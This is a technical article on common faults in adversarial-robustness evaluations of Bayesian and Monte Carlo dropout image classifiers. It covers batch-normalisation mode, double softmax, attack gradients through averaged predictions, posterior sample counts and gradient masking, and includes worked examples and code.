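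Keras and PyTorch both turn dropout off in evaluation mode. The quickest way to turn it back on for Monte Carlo dropout is to put the whole network into training mode, with `model.train()` in PyTorch or `K.set_learning_phase(True)` in older versions of Keras. The same command makes batch normalisation use the current batch's statistics. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* says that the mode affects both kinds of layer and leaves the choice to the user.

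In a PyTorch forum thread, *Using nn.Dropout2d at eval() time (for modelling uncertainty)*, one user suggested calling `model.train()` whenever dropout should stay on at test time. Another user, whose network contained batch normalisation, had put the whole model into training mode and got very low accuracy on familiar classes.

Even a library written for uncertainty estimation can leave batch normalisation in training mode by mistake. In lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.mc_dropout*, the function that activates dropout first puts the whole model into training mode, then goes through the layers one by one. One branch should return batch normalisation layers to evaluation mode, but it never runs because an earlier branch catches every layer that is a PyTorch module, including batch normalisation.

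### Correct settings in Keras and PyTorch

In Keras, the developer can set the mode separately for each part when building the network:

```python
x = backbone(inputs, training=False)             # batch norm: stored statistics
x = keras.layers.Dropout(0.5)(x, training=True)  # dropout: always random
outputs = keras.layers.Dense(2, activation="softmax")(x)
```

If the backbone (a pretrained network without its final layer) contains dropout layers that should stay random, each needs its own `training=True`. Alternatively, setting `trainable=False` on the batch normalisation layers makes them use their stored statistics and, according to Keras' *Dropout layer*, has no effect on dropout.

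In PyTorch, the order of the commands matters:

```python
model.eval()                                     # every layer: evaluation mode
for m in model.modules():
    if isinstance(m, torch.nn.modules.dropout._DropoutNd):
        m.train()                                # dropout layers only: random again
```

A later call to `model.eval()` switches dropout off again, and a later call to `model.train()` puts batch normalisation back into training mode. TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.mc_dropout* avoids the first problem by redefining the command so that the chosen dropout layers stay on.

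In PyTorch, the loop above doesn't find dropout that the code applies through a function instead of a layer. A batch normalisation layer created with `track_running_stats=False` stores no running averages, so it uses the current batch's statistics in both training and evaluation modes.

### One shift, four results

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary images, and an attack raises it by 2 on every image it alters. We set $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ and ignore $\eta$ to keep the arithmetic simple. The table compares an unaltered image, where the feature is 0, with an altered image, where it is 2.

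| Source of the statistics | Mean | Variance | Unaltered image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored averages | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Batch of altered images only | 2 | 1 | (none in batch) | 0 |
| Batch with half the images altered | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Batch with 1 image in 100 altered | 0.02 | 1.04 | −0.02 | 1.94 |

Normalising with stored averages preserves the shift of 2. In a batch of altered images, the batch mean is also 2, so normalisation subtracts the whole shift. In the half-and-half batch, the mean is 1. Each half has a variance of 1 around its own mean, and the distance of 1 between each half's mean and the batch mean adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. The altered image's value of 2 therefore becomes $(2-1)/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$.

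Suppose the later layers label an image "dog" when this feature exceeds 1, and the altered image shows a cat. The attack succeeds with stored averages. It also succeeds when the altered image is batched with 99 ordinary ones, but it fails in the other two batches. In the mixed batch, the feature's value for the unaltered image changes from 0 to −0.71.

Batch normalisation in training mode can also improve a detector's results. Researchers often run clean, noisy and adversarial images through the network in separate batches. Each group then gets its own means and variances, so the uncertainty scores may differ between groups because of the batching. A deployed detector that receives images one at a time or in mixed batches doesn't have these separate statistics.

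### How much the mode can change a result

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, measured the effect on ordinary networks. They kept the weights the same and replaced the stored statistics with those of the batch under test, which consisted of attacked images when they measured robustness. These are some of their accuracies, in per cent:

| Data and radius | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
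|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.06 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

On MNIST, switching modes raises robust accuracy by more than 60 points but changes clean accuracy by only 0.1, so an evaluator who switched by accident would see nothing wrong in the clean results.

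Awais and colleagues attributed the networks' vulnerability to the stored statistics. They found that an attack shifts many of the same features in batch after batch, so averages from clean images no longer fit. That agrees with the example above, but the gain from using batch statistics depends on the batch being full of attacked images. An attack on one image among many ordinary ones would remain almost as effective. Awais and colleagues didn't propose batch statistics as a practical remedy because large batches may not be available at test time. They designed a different normalisation layer instead.

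*An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses* (2020) presents test-time batch statistics as a possible defense. Its network reached 69% accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.1, compared with 23% for the baseline. However, the baseline was a separately trained network without the added batch normalisation layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using batch statistics at test time. The review also didn't test this defense with PGD.

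For OOD inputs, the clearest evidence comes from models that estimate how probable an image is. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, trained one on FashionMNIST and measured its score in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less probable image. In evaluation mode, clothing scored 2.92 and handwritten digits 1.74, so the model assigned the unfamiliar digits a higher probability than the clothes. In training mode, clothing scored 2.94 and digits 9.47. They saw a similar change for adversarial images and built a detector on the effect. *DisCoPatch* (2025) also uses batch statistics to detect OOD inputs. Such detectors are legitimate if their users can supply suitable batches, but the result should be attributed to the whole procedure, including the batching. Evaluators who use batch statistics by accident would attribute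 the same gain to the network's uncertainty.

### The cats-and-dogs detector

Smith and Gal replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, with a dropout layer and a new two-class output layer. They then trained it on ASIRRA, a collection of cat and dog pictures. The pretrained layers had no dropout, so all the randomness came from the added dropout layer near the end of the network. They averaged 20 forward passes for each prediction.

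The detector had to separate adversarial images from two kinds of harmless image: ordinary test pictures and test pictures with Gaussian noise. The noisy pictures were a sensible control, because a useful detector should not raise an alarm at every small disturbance. Smith and Gal used three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and a version of BIM with momentum. At a radius of 5 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, they reported these AUCs (0.5 means guessing):

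| Attack | Total uncertainty (entropy) | Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | Labels changed, dropout on | Labels changed, dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% | 75.7% |
| BIM with momentum | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| FGSM | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% | 51.7% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful AUC, and even that was far from reliable. When they counted only the FGSM images that had changed the label, the AUC for mutual information fell to 0.497. The entropy scores were far below chance, so the network was usually more certain about adversarial images than about harmless ones. Smith and Gal suspected that the data contained many ambiguous images with high aleatoric uncertainty.

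They also wrote that they did not consider dropout alone "a very convincing defence". They blamed dropout's crude approximation of the posterior and hoped that better uncertainty estimates would make networks harder to fool. Their discussion still describes dropout networks as harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in the cats-and-dogs results all three attacks changed the label more often with dropout on.

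Smith and Gal also noticed that averaging over dropout passes made the network less accurate than a single pass without dropout, and suggested that the high dropout rate might be the cause. If only the dropout version ran in training mode, batch normalisation could also have contributed, since using batch statistics lowered the accuracy of Awais and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on clean images by about five points. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

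### The faults in its code

Feng and colleagues found the command `K.set_learning_phase(True)` in the public code, at the start of the function that builds the ResNet. It kept dropout on, as intended, but also left batch normalisation in training mode. The code processed the clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, so they concluded that the detector may have used batch statistics to tell the groups apart. They didn't measure how much this contributed to the original AUC.

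The second fault was that the code recentred the noisy images from the 0 to 255 scale, added noise and then clipped every value to between 0 and 1. For example, if recentring subtracts 117, a bright pixel of 200 becomes 83 and a dark pixel of 60 becomes −57. Clipping turns these into 1 and 0, so a difference of 140 brightness levels shrinks to 1. For a network that takes inputs on the wider range, every picture treated this way is almost the same flat grey square.

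Posterior samples hardly disagreed on these images, so their epistemic uncertainty was very small. This made the detector look better, because the noisy images counted as harmless and low uncertainty was the right answer for them. An invented case shows how large the benefit can be. Let half of the harmless images be clean and half noisy. If the detector can only guess between clean and adversarial images but always ranks the clipped images lowest, its AUC is

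$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0) = 0.75$$

A score slightly above the reported 0.728 can thus come from a detector that has no ability to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary photographs.

The two faults also interacted. When Feng and colleagues corrected only the batch normalisation, the clipped images became more misleading, probably because batch statistics had scaled the tiny differences between these images back up to a normal size, while stored statistics left the images nearly identical. A better score after fixing only one fault therefore does not confirm the original result.

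The attack was also weaker than it should have been because it applied the softmax function twice. Feng and colleagues corrected all three errors and repeated the test at a radius of 10/255. They plotted selective accuracy, which rises as the detector rejects more inputs if it rejects the misclassified ones first. The new curves were flat or falling, so rejecting inputs by uncertainty was no better than rejecting them at random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

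Ten steps of PGD were enough for this result, and forty steps made the detector worse. Because the gradients became small during the longer attack, Feng and colleagues also built a two-stage attack called TransferPGD+. It first attacks the network with dropout switched off, which gives a steadier target. Starting from the resulting images, it then takes 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the full dropout network. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

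The original AUCs and the corrected curves measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Selective accuracy depends on whether the network labels an image correctly, and AUC doesn't. For example, if an adversarial image fails to change the label, AUC still treats it as an image to detect, but selective accuracy counts it as a correct prediction. Feng and colleagues call the two measures incomparable and give no corrected AUC. Their results refute the evidence for the detector but don't show how much of the 0.728 came from each fault.

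### Keep the stored statistics fixed during the attack

An attack calls the network many times, and in training mode each call updates the stored statistics. Take the feature with mean 0 again, and suppose that a 40-step attack keeps the whole batch shifted by 2. With PyTorch's default weight, the stored mean afterwards is

$$2\,(1 - 0.9^{40}) = 1.97$$

With the Keras default it is 0.66. If the evaluator then switches to evaluation mode, the layer subtracts most or part of the attack's shift, even from a single image. The attack has changed the network under test, so predictions on clean images will get worse too. Turning off gradient computation in PyTorch doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change the layer's mode.

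*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the two modes in adversarial training, where a network learns from attacked images. It notes that published methods differ in the mode they use to craft these images. In one comparison, switching from training to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy from 84.50% to 85.17% and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, from 50.94% to 51.54%. The paper recommends evaluation mode because training mode records statistics from every intermediate step, which blurs the averages that the network later uses.

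Those differences are small, but they concern how to train a network. An attack on a trained network should use the same stored batch-normalisation statistics as the final prediction. Otherwise it searches for weaknesses in a different function from the one being evaluated.

### Checks that catch these faults

Most of these checks take a few minutes. The first two require dropout to be off, because its random draws would otherwise change the output each time. The batch normalisation layers must stay as they are in the real evaluation.

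| Check | What to do | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size one | Predict an image alone and then inside a full batch | The probabilities differ by more than rounding error |
| Different neighbours | Predict a clean image among clean images and then among attacked ones | The probabilities change |
| Shuffled batches | Mix clean, noisy and attacked images at random and repeat the detection test | The score differs clearly from the one for separate groups |
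| Stored statistics | Save them before the attack and compare them afterwards | Any value has changed |
| Pixel range | Print the minimum, maximum and mean of each group before and after preprocessing | One group has a different range, or most of its pixels sit at a limit |
| Size of the change | Compute the largest pixel difference between each original and its altered copy | It exceeds the radius or is far below it |

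Shuffling can reveal that a detector depends on inputs being batched separately, but each prediction in a shuffled batch still depends on the other inputs in it. The evaluator must therefore also switch batch normalisation to evaluation mode.

The pixel-range check or a look at a few of the noisy images would have shown at once that the cat and dog images were clipped. Comparing the network's uncertainty on clean and noisy images also helps. If noise appears to make the network much more certain, the evaluator should inspect the control images before trusting the detector.

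The attack radius must be in the same units as the pixels. If the code applies a radius of 8/255 to images on a 0 to 255 scale, no pixel can change by more than a thirtieth of one brightness level, and almost any network will look robust. Preprocessing can also rescale the radius. For instance, dividing the pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies it by four. It is safest to make preprocessing part of the model, so that the attack changes the original pixels and clips them to their original range.

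### Models that depend on the batch by design

Some methods use batch statistics on purpose. Monte Carlo batch normalisation gets its uncertainty from random variation in these statistics instead of from dropout. A TorchUncertainty tutorial fits such a model with eight sets of statistics and a batch size of 16. The statistics come from training images, so the other images in a test batch should not affect an image's prediction. The model should therefore pass the neighbour check once the evaluator fixes the choice of statistics.

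Test-time adaptation can make the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. It adjusts a trained network to new conditions using the unlabelled inputs that arrive during use, and many versions start by recomputing the batch normalisation statistics. This can help when all the images have changed in a similar way, but *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes how an attacker can change some images in a batch to alter the outputs for others. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents a gradient-based attack that puts a trigger on the victim image and alters other images in the batch so that the shared mean and variance push the victim towards a chosen label.

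*MedBN* (2024) proposes replacing the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values can't move far. If a feature has the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, its mean and median are both 0. If an attacker adds a fifth value of 50, the mean rises to 10 but the median rises only to 0.5.

The usual threat model is incomplete for models that use batch statistics at test time, because it limits only the change to the image under test. The robustness claim must also state the batch size, how many of the other inputs the attacker controls and how much the attacker may change each one. The attack should compute its gradients through the batch statistics, since the deployed model uses them.

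## Compute the attack gradient through the averaged prediction

Unlike an ordinary network, a BNN gives a different output for each posterior sample, so the evaluator has to decide which gradient the attack should use. Several published robustness tests used a gradient that doesn't match how a BNN chooses its label. Some also passed probabilities to a loss function designed for logits.

### Three gradients to choose from

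Let $p_t$ be the probability that posterior sample $t$ gives to the correct class. An attack can try to raise any of three losses:

| Attack | Loss |
|---|---|
| Single sample | $-\ln p_t$ for one randomly drawn $t$ |
| Average loss | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(-\ln p_t\right)$ |
| Mean prediction | $-\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right)$ |

Code that averages the per-sample gradients implements the average-loss attack, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss. The mean-prediction attack instead averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

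A BNN's label comes from its mean prediction, so an attack succeeds only if it shifts that mean enough to change the label. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker et al., 2021) defines both the label and the robust accuracy of a BNN through the averaged softmax outputs. A single-sample attack targets only one of the networks in that average and relies on the others making the same mistake. The average-loss attack uses all of them, but it can greatly increase the average loss without changing the label.

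Researchers use "expectation over transformation" (EOT) as the general name for attacking a random classifier through an average. Feng and colleagues use the term for the mean-prediction attack and note that some other works average gradients instead. Attack software also offers EOT, and SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* combines it with PGD. Because "EOT" can refer to averaging either predictions or gradients, a paper should print the formula its code uses.

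The two averaged attacks differ only in how they weight the samples:

$$\nabla_x\left(-\ln \bar p\right) = \sum_{t} \frac{p_t}{\sum_s p_s}\,\nabla_x\left(-\ln p_t\right)$$

The average loss weights every sample by $1/T$. The loss of the mean prediction gives more weight to samples that still assign the correct class a high probability, which are the ones the attacker has yet to fool.

### An example with numbers

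With two classes, a sample's margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and the sample's prediction is correct when the margin is positive. Suppose one of two samples gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. The table shows how fast each loss rises as a sample's margin falls.

| | Sample at 0.9 | Sample at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, $(1-p_t)/T$ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
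| Loss of the mean, $p_t(1-p_t)/\sum_s p_s$ | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The average-loss attack puts ten times as much weight on the sample that is already wrong. That sample can lower the mean prediction by at most 0.0005, because its probability is almost zero. The mean-prediction attack instead puts about 90 times as much weight on the sample that is still right.

With these two samples the mean is 0.45, so the label is already wrong. A third sample at 0.9 brings the mean up to 0.60 and makes the label correct again. Now suppose the attacker can lower one sample's margin by 3:

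| Margin lowered | Mean prediction | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample at 0.001 | 0.60 to 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| One sample at 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Only the second change makes the classifier err, but the first raises the average loss nearly three times as much.

The negative logarithm is convex, so the average of the per-sample losses is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction. This is useful in training, because lowering the average loss also lowers an upper bound on the loss of the mean prediction. Variational inference minimises such an average. An attacker wants a high loss on the mean prediction, and raising the upper bound doesn't necessarily raise that loss. An evaluator who reuses the training loss for the attack therefore gets the weaker attack without noticing. Feng and colleagues likewise call averaged gradients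 a weaker attack when the loss is convex.

When the samples give similar probabilities, the weights are nearly equal and the two attacks take almost the same steps. The steps differ more when the samples disagree, which is also when a BNN behaves least like an ordinary network. The average-loss attack can still succeed by chance on an image where the other attack fails, so an evaluator who has run both should count an image as broken if either succeeds.

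Another mistake is to average the logits before the softmax. In the three-sample example, the margins are 2.2, 2.2 and −6.9. Their average is −0.84, which gives the correct label a probability of only 0.30, so the predicted label is wrong. The real classifier averages the probabilities instead, and still predicts the correct label with probability 0.60. An attack that monitors averaged logits would stop here and wrongly report success.

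### How many posterior samples an attack needs

The gradient from a few samples is a noisy estimate of the gradient from the whole posterior, and FGSM and PGD use only its sign at each pixel. Suppose the gradient at some pixel is normally distributed across samples, with a mean half its standard deviation. A single sample then gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging ten samples reduces this to 6%, and averaging forty reduces it to 0.1%. If the mean is only a tenth of the standard deviation, the average of 100 samples still has the wrong sign 16% of the time. Each such pixel contributes less to the attack, but an image has many of them.

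In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM with 1 to 20 samples and ten-step PGD with 1 to 15 samples per step on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They always used 50 samples for the final prediction. They also tried a shortcut without sampling, which sets every weight to its posterior mean, attacks that ordinary network with one FGSM step, and tests the images on the BNN. The shortcut matched FGSM with up to five samples on MNIST and up to seven on FashionMNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for five-sample FGSM.

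The shortcut takes little compute and gives a lower limit for the sample count. If FGSM on the BNN does worse than FGSM on the mean-weight network, the BNN attack is using too few samples. The shortcut didn't work as well with PGD, because the repeated steps fitted the images too closely to the single fixed network.

PGD with a single fresh sample at each step did surprisingly well. Däubener and colleagues suggest that the ten steps act roughly like ten samples, since each small step adds a little of a different sample's gradient and the errors partly cancel. This works only if the steps are small enough that earlier ones still affect the final image.

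For the networks that Feng and colleagues attacked, 10 samples per step were clearly enough, because 40 steps of PGD reduced every BNN's accuracy to under 7%. When an attack fails, evaluators can't conclude that they used enough samples without checking. Feng and colleagues also cite Zimmermann, who found in 2019 that an adversarially trained BNN called Adv-BNN lost much of its apparent robustness once the attack used expected gradients.

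Three checks show whether the count is high enough:

- Compute the gradient twice with independent samples and count the pixels where the signs agree. Unrelated gradients agree on about half of them.
- Double the number of samples per step until robust accuracy stops falling.
- Score the finished images with fresh samples, and with more of them than the attack used. An attack can overfit to the samples it saw, and scoring with the same ones would hide this.

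A deep ensemble or a stored list of HMC samples is simpler, because the attack can include every network in the average and so has no sampling noise.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* raises a subtler problem. The gradient of the loss of the mean prediction is a ratio of two averages:

$$\nabla_x\left(-\ln \bar p\right) = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\left[\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x, w)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_w\left[p(y \mid x, w)\right]}$$

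Even if sample averages estimate the numerator and the denominator without bias, the ratio of those estimates is biased when the number of samples is finite. The paper removes this bias with a multilevel estimator, which starts from a rough estimate based on few samples and adds corrections. Each correction is the difference between the estimate from a larger set of samples and the average of the estimates from its two halves. The algorithm computes only a few randomly chosen corrections and divides each by the probability of choosing it, so the total is right on average.

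This bias makes no difference to an ordinary FGSM or PGD step against one correct label, because the denominator is a single positive number and can't change the gradient's sign at any pixel. It does matter for attacks that use the size of the gradient and attacks that steer the prediction towards a chosen distribution over several labels, as those in the paper do.

### How the softmax gets applied twice

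Most attack libraries are built for ordinary networks, which output logits. Their cross-entropy function applies the softmax and takes the logarithm together to reduce rounding errors. A BNN outputs probabilities. If the evaluator passes these to the cross-entropy function, it treats them as logits and applies the softmax again.

This double softmax flattens the probabilities. With two classes, a mean prediction of (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.73, 0.27). With ten classes, complete certainty turns into 0.232 for the predicted class and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss then has a narrow range whose width is exactly 1, whatever the number of classes $K$:

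$$\ln(K - 1 + e) - 1 \;\le\; L_{\text{double}} \;\le\; \ln(K - 1 + e)$$

| Classes | Highest possible probability | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 3.62 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

These limits make the fault easy to detect. An accurate and confident ten-class network should have a loss near zero on clean images, so an average of about 1.5 is suspicious. During a successful attack, the loss can exceed 10 when computed correctly, but with a second softmax it stays at or below 2.46.

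According to Feng and colleagues, the code for all the earlier work they examined applies the softmax twice. In the code for Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs detector, the network's last layer contained a softmax, and the default loss in the attack library CleverHans added another.

One remedy is to take the logarithm of the mean prediction and use a loss that has no softmax of its own, such as PyTorch's `NLLLoss`. Another works with any library that expects logits. Applying the softmax to the logarithms of a set of probabilities gives back the same probabilities, so the evaluator can wrap the BNN in a function that returns $\ln \bar p$:

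```python
def log_mean_prediction(net, x, T=10):
    # net(x) returns logits and draws a new posterior sample at each call
    logp = torch.stack([F.log_softmax(net(x), dim=-1) for _ in range(T)])
    return torch.logsumexp(logp, dim=0) - math.log(T)
```

The wrapper also ensures that the attack uses the mean prediction, because it averages the probabilities before the library computes a loss.

### How much harm a second softmax does

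Feng and colleagues explain that the second softmax makes the probabilities more uniform, which weakens the attack. In each case they corrected it together with other faults, and they give no figure for its separate effect. The analysis below is based on the formulas, not on experiments, and suggests that the harm is often small for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient.

With two classes, the two losses are

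$$L = -\ln \bar p_y, \qquad L_{\text{double}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,1 - 2\bar p_y}\right)$$

With two classes, as in the cats-and-dogs detector, both losses depend only on $\bar p_y$, the mean probability of the correct class, and both rise when it falls. Their gradients therefore point in the same direction, so a sign step is the same for either loss. Rounding could still make a difference, but when $\bar p_y$ is close to 1 the second softmax only reduces the gradient to about 54% of its correct size. If the detector's attack used the mean prediction, the second softmax can hardly have changed the adversarial images.

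With more classes, the double-softmax loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. While the network is confident, all the wrong classes have probabilities near zero, and the gradients of the two losses point in nearly the same direction. As confidence falls, the directions can differ. Suppose the mean prediction is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first class is correct, and brightening one pixel changes the three probabilities by +0.001, +0.050 and −0.051. The correct loss falls by 0.0017, so a normal attack darkens the pixel. The double-softmax loss rises by 0.0028, so the faulty attack brightens it. Brightening is the better choice here because it cuts the correct class's lead over the second class from 0.300 to 0.251. With four or more classes, the second softmax can also make the step worse.

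The second softmax can partly offset the other mistake. If the code applies it to each sample and then averages the losses, the weights in the two-sample example change from 0.05 and 0.50 to 0.028 and 0.0007. Most of the weight is then where it should be, on the sample that is still right. This happens because the double-softmax loss is almost linear in the probability, and for a linear loss the average of the losses equals the loss of the average probability. Removing only the second softmax from such code could therefore weaken the attack.

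The fault is still worth fixing. Attacks that weigh the loss against the size of the change, or that require a certain margin between logits, depend on the scale of the outputs. For instance, an attack that requires a margin of 5 can never reach it with probabilities, which differ by at most 1. The calculation also covers single steps in exact arithmetic, while a real attack takes many steps with rounded numbers. To measure the effect, an evaluator can correct everything else first and then run the attack with and without the second softmax.

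### One random network and a step of 100,000

In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) proposed a training penalty to make BNNs more robust. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A BNN's weights are random, so Zhang and colleagues used the expected spectral norm. They proved that, with common activation functions, a layer's output changes on average by no more than this norm times the length of the change in its input. Their penalty keeps an upper bound on the expected norm small, so an attacker's change to the input grows less as it passes through the network.

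They tested the penalty with FGSM and PGD. The largest gain they reported was for a fully connected BNN on MNIST, whose accuracy under FGSM at a radius of 0.16 rose from 9.0% to 43.7%.

Feng and colleagues found two serious faults in the evaluation code. The attack computed its gradient on one randomly drawn network, even though the label should come from the mean prediction. PGD's step size was also far too large. Their text gives it as 10,000, but the code they reproduce sets it to `1e5`, or 100,000.

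The difference between these two numbers has no effect, because any step of at least twice the radius gives the same result. At a radius of 0.16, a pixel with an original value of 0.5 may range from 0.34 to 0.66. A step of 100,000 moves it far outside that range, and the projection returns it to 0.34 or 0.66. If the next gradient has the opposite sign, the pixel jumps to the other limit. After each step, every pixel with a nonzero gradient is therefore at one of its two limits, and the attack never tests the values between them.

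The step size also made using a single random sample more damaging. Small PGD steps accumulate, so the errors of different samples partly cancel, as Däubener and colleagues observed. Here each step overwrote the previous one, so after 15 steps the final image depended on the gradient of one random network at one corner.

In the corrected attack, Feng and colleagues averaged the softmax outputs of 20 samples before computing the loss and set the PGD step to a tenth of the radius. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent. The first two columns are Zhang and colleagues' published figures, and the last two come from Feng and colleagues, who retrained the network with the penalty.

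| Radius and attack | Published, no penalty | Published, penalty | Rerun, original attack | Rerun, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16, FGSM | 9.0 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 24.0 |
| 0.16, PGD | 4.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.3, FGSM | 5.1 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.3, PGD | not reported | not reported | 3.6 | 0.04 |

With the original attack, the rerun comes close to all three published figures for the penalised network, so the later drop is due to the change of attack, not a worse copy of the network.

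The published table contained strong evidence against robustness even before the attack was corrected. Under PGD at 0.16, the network with the penalty was right 9.5% of the time, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lowest result is the one that counts, and the 43.7% under FGSM doesn't change the estimate. Correcting the attack removed most of the remaining accuracy.

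The rerun does not show whether the penalty still helps a little, because Feng and colleagues give no corrected result for a network without it. They also report no rerun of the convolutional BNN, which had the largest published gain under PGD on MNIST, from 36.5% to 49.2% at a radius of 0.08.

Readers of the paper couldn't have known the step size. Zhang and colleagues refer to a supplement for the implementation details, but it lists the network designs and the penalty strength and omits the PGD step size, the number of steps and the number of posterior samples. A methods section should state all three.

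Feng and colleagues also say this code applies the softmax twice, though the lines they reproduce don't clearly show that. Their fix treats the outputs of the posterior samples as logits and applies the softmax to them. If the original call also returned logits, its cross-entropy loss correctly applied the softmax only once.

### The same faults in a paper on guarantees

Wicker and colleagues trained BNNs to resist the worst change within a radius. For each set of weights $w$, they replaced the usual probability of the correct class with a mixture of the ordinary case and the worst case:

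$$p(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p_y(x, w) + (1 - \lambda) \min_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} p_y(x', w)$$

Here $p_y(x, w)$ is the softmax probability of the correct class, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the unaltered image counts. Training then favours weights that keep the correct class probable across the whole region. Since nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a large network, Wicker and colleagues replaced it with a lower bound, computed by passing the full range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer.

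Their code also contained an ordinary gradient attack. Feng and colleagues found that this attack averaged gradients and applied the softmax twice. The code behind the vanishing-gradient claims of Carbone and colleagues had the same two faults. For a BNN trained with HMC on FashionMNIST, the faulty attack gave a robust accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.1. Feng and colleagues expect about 6% with both faults corrected. They mention these figures only in passing, without a table, and don't separate the effects of the two faults.

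The correction doesn't affect the paper's main results, which are certified bounds and don't depend on an attack. Wicker and colleagues report that up to 73% of FashionMNIST test images are provably safe at the same radius of 0.1. The same network can't have a valid certificate of 73% and be reduced to 6% by an attack. The most likely explanation is that the 6% belongs to a network trained in the standard way, but Feng and colleagues don't say how it was trained.

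## Recognise gradients that mislead the attack

An attack can target the mean prediction with the right loss and still fail through gradient masking, where its gradient is zero or points the wrong way. In classifiers that average over posterior samples, gradient masking has three main causes: confident outputs whose gradients round to zero, noise from the random samples, and gradients that cancel in the average. The best-known theoretical argument for the robustness of BNNs concerns cancellation, but rounding to zero affected the experiments used to support it.

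Gradient masking is common among published defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses from one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defense had claimed.

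### Saturated outputs in 32-bit arithmetic

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$ become zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne y)$$

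With two classes, these two numbers should always be equal in size and opposite in sign. The table shows their values computed in 32-bit arithmetic as the margin between the two logits grows.

| Margin | Stored $p_y$ | Gradient at the correct logit | Gradient at the wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 80 | 1 | 0 | $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$ |
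| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tiny gradient doesn't weaken FGSM or PGD, because they use only its sign. Once the margin reaches about 17, however, the attack loses the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit, leaving only the part that raises the wrong one. From about 104, the whole gradient is zero, and so is its sign. The attack then doesn't change the image, and the evaluator counts the image as having withstood it.

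BNNs can easily reach such margins if the prior allows large weights. For example, if the weights leading to an output are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum over 1,024 units with activation 1 has a standard deviation of 32. Further wide layers multiply the scale again.

Saturation also changes which loss works best. Take 250 posterior samples, of which 240 are right with a margin of 110 and 10 are wrong by the same margin:

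| Attack | Gradient from the 240 right samples | Gradient from the 10 wrong samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Zero | Full size |
| Loss of the mean prediction | Zero | Zero |
| Average loss with a second softmax | Zero | Zero |

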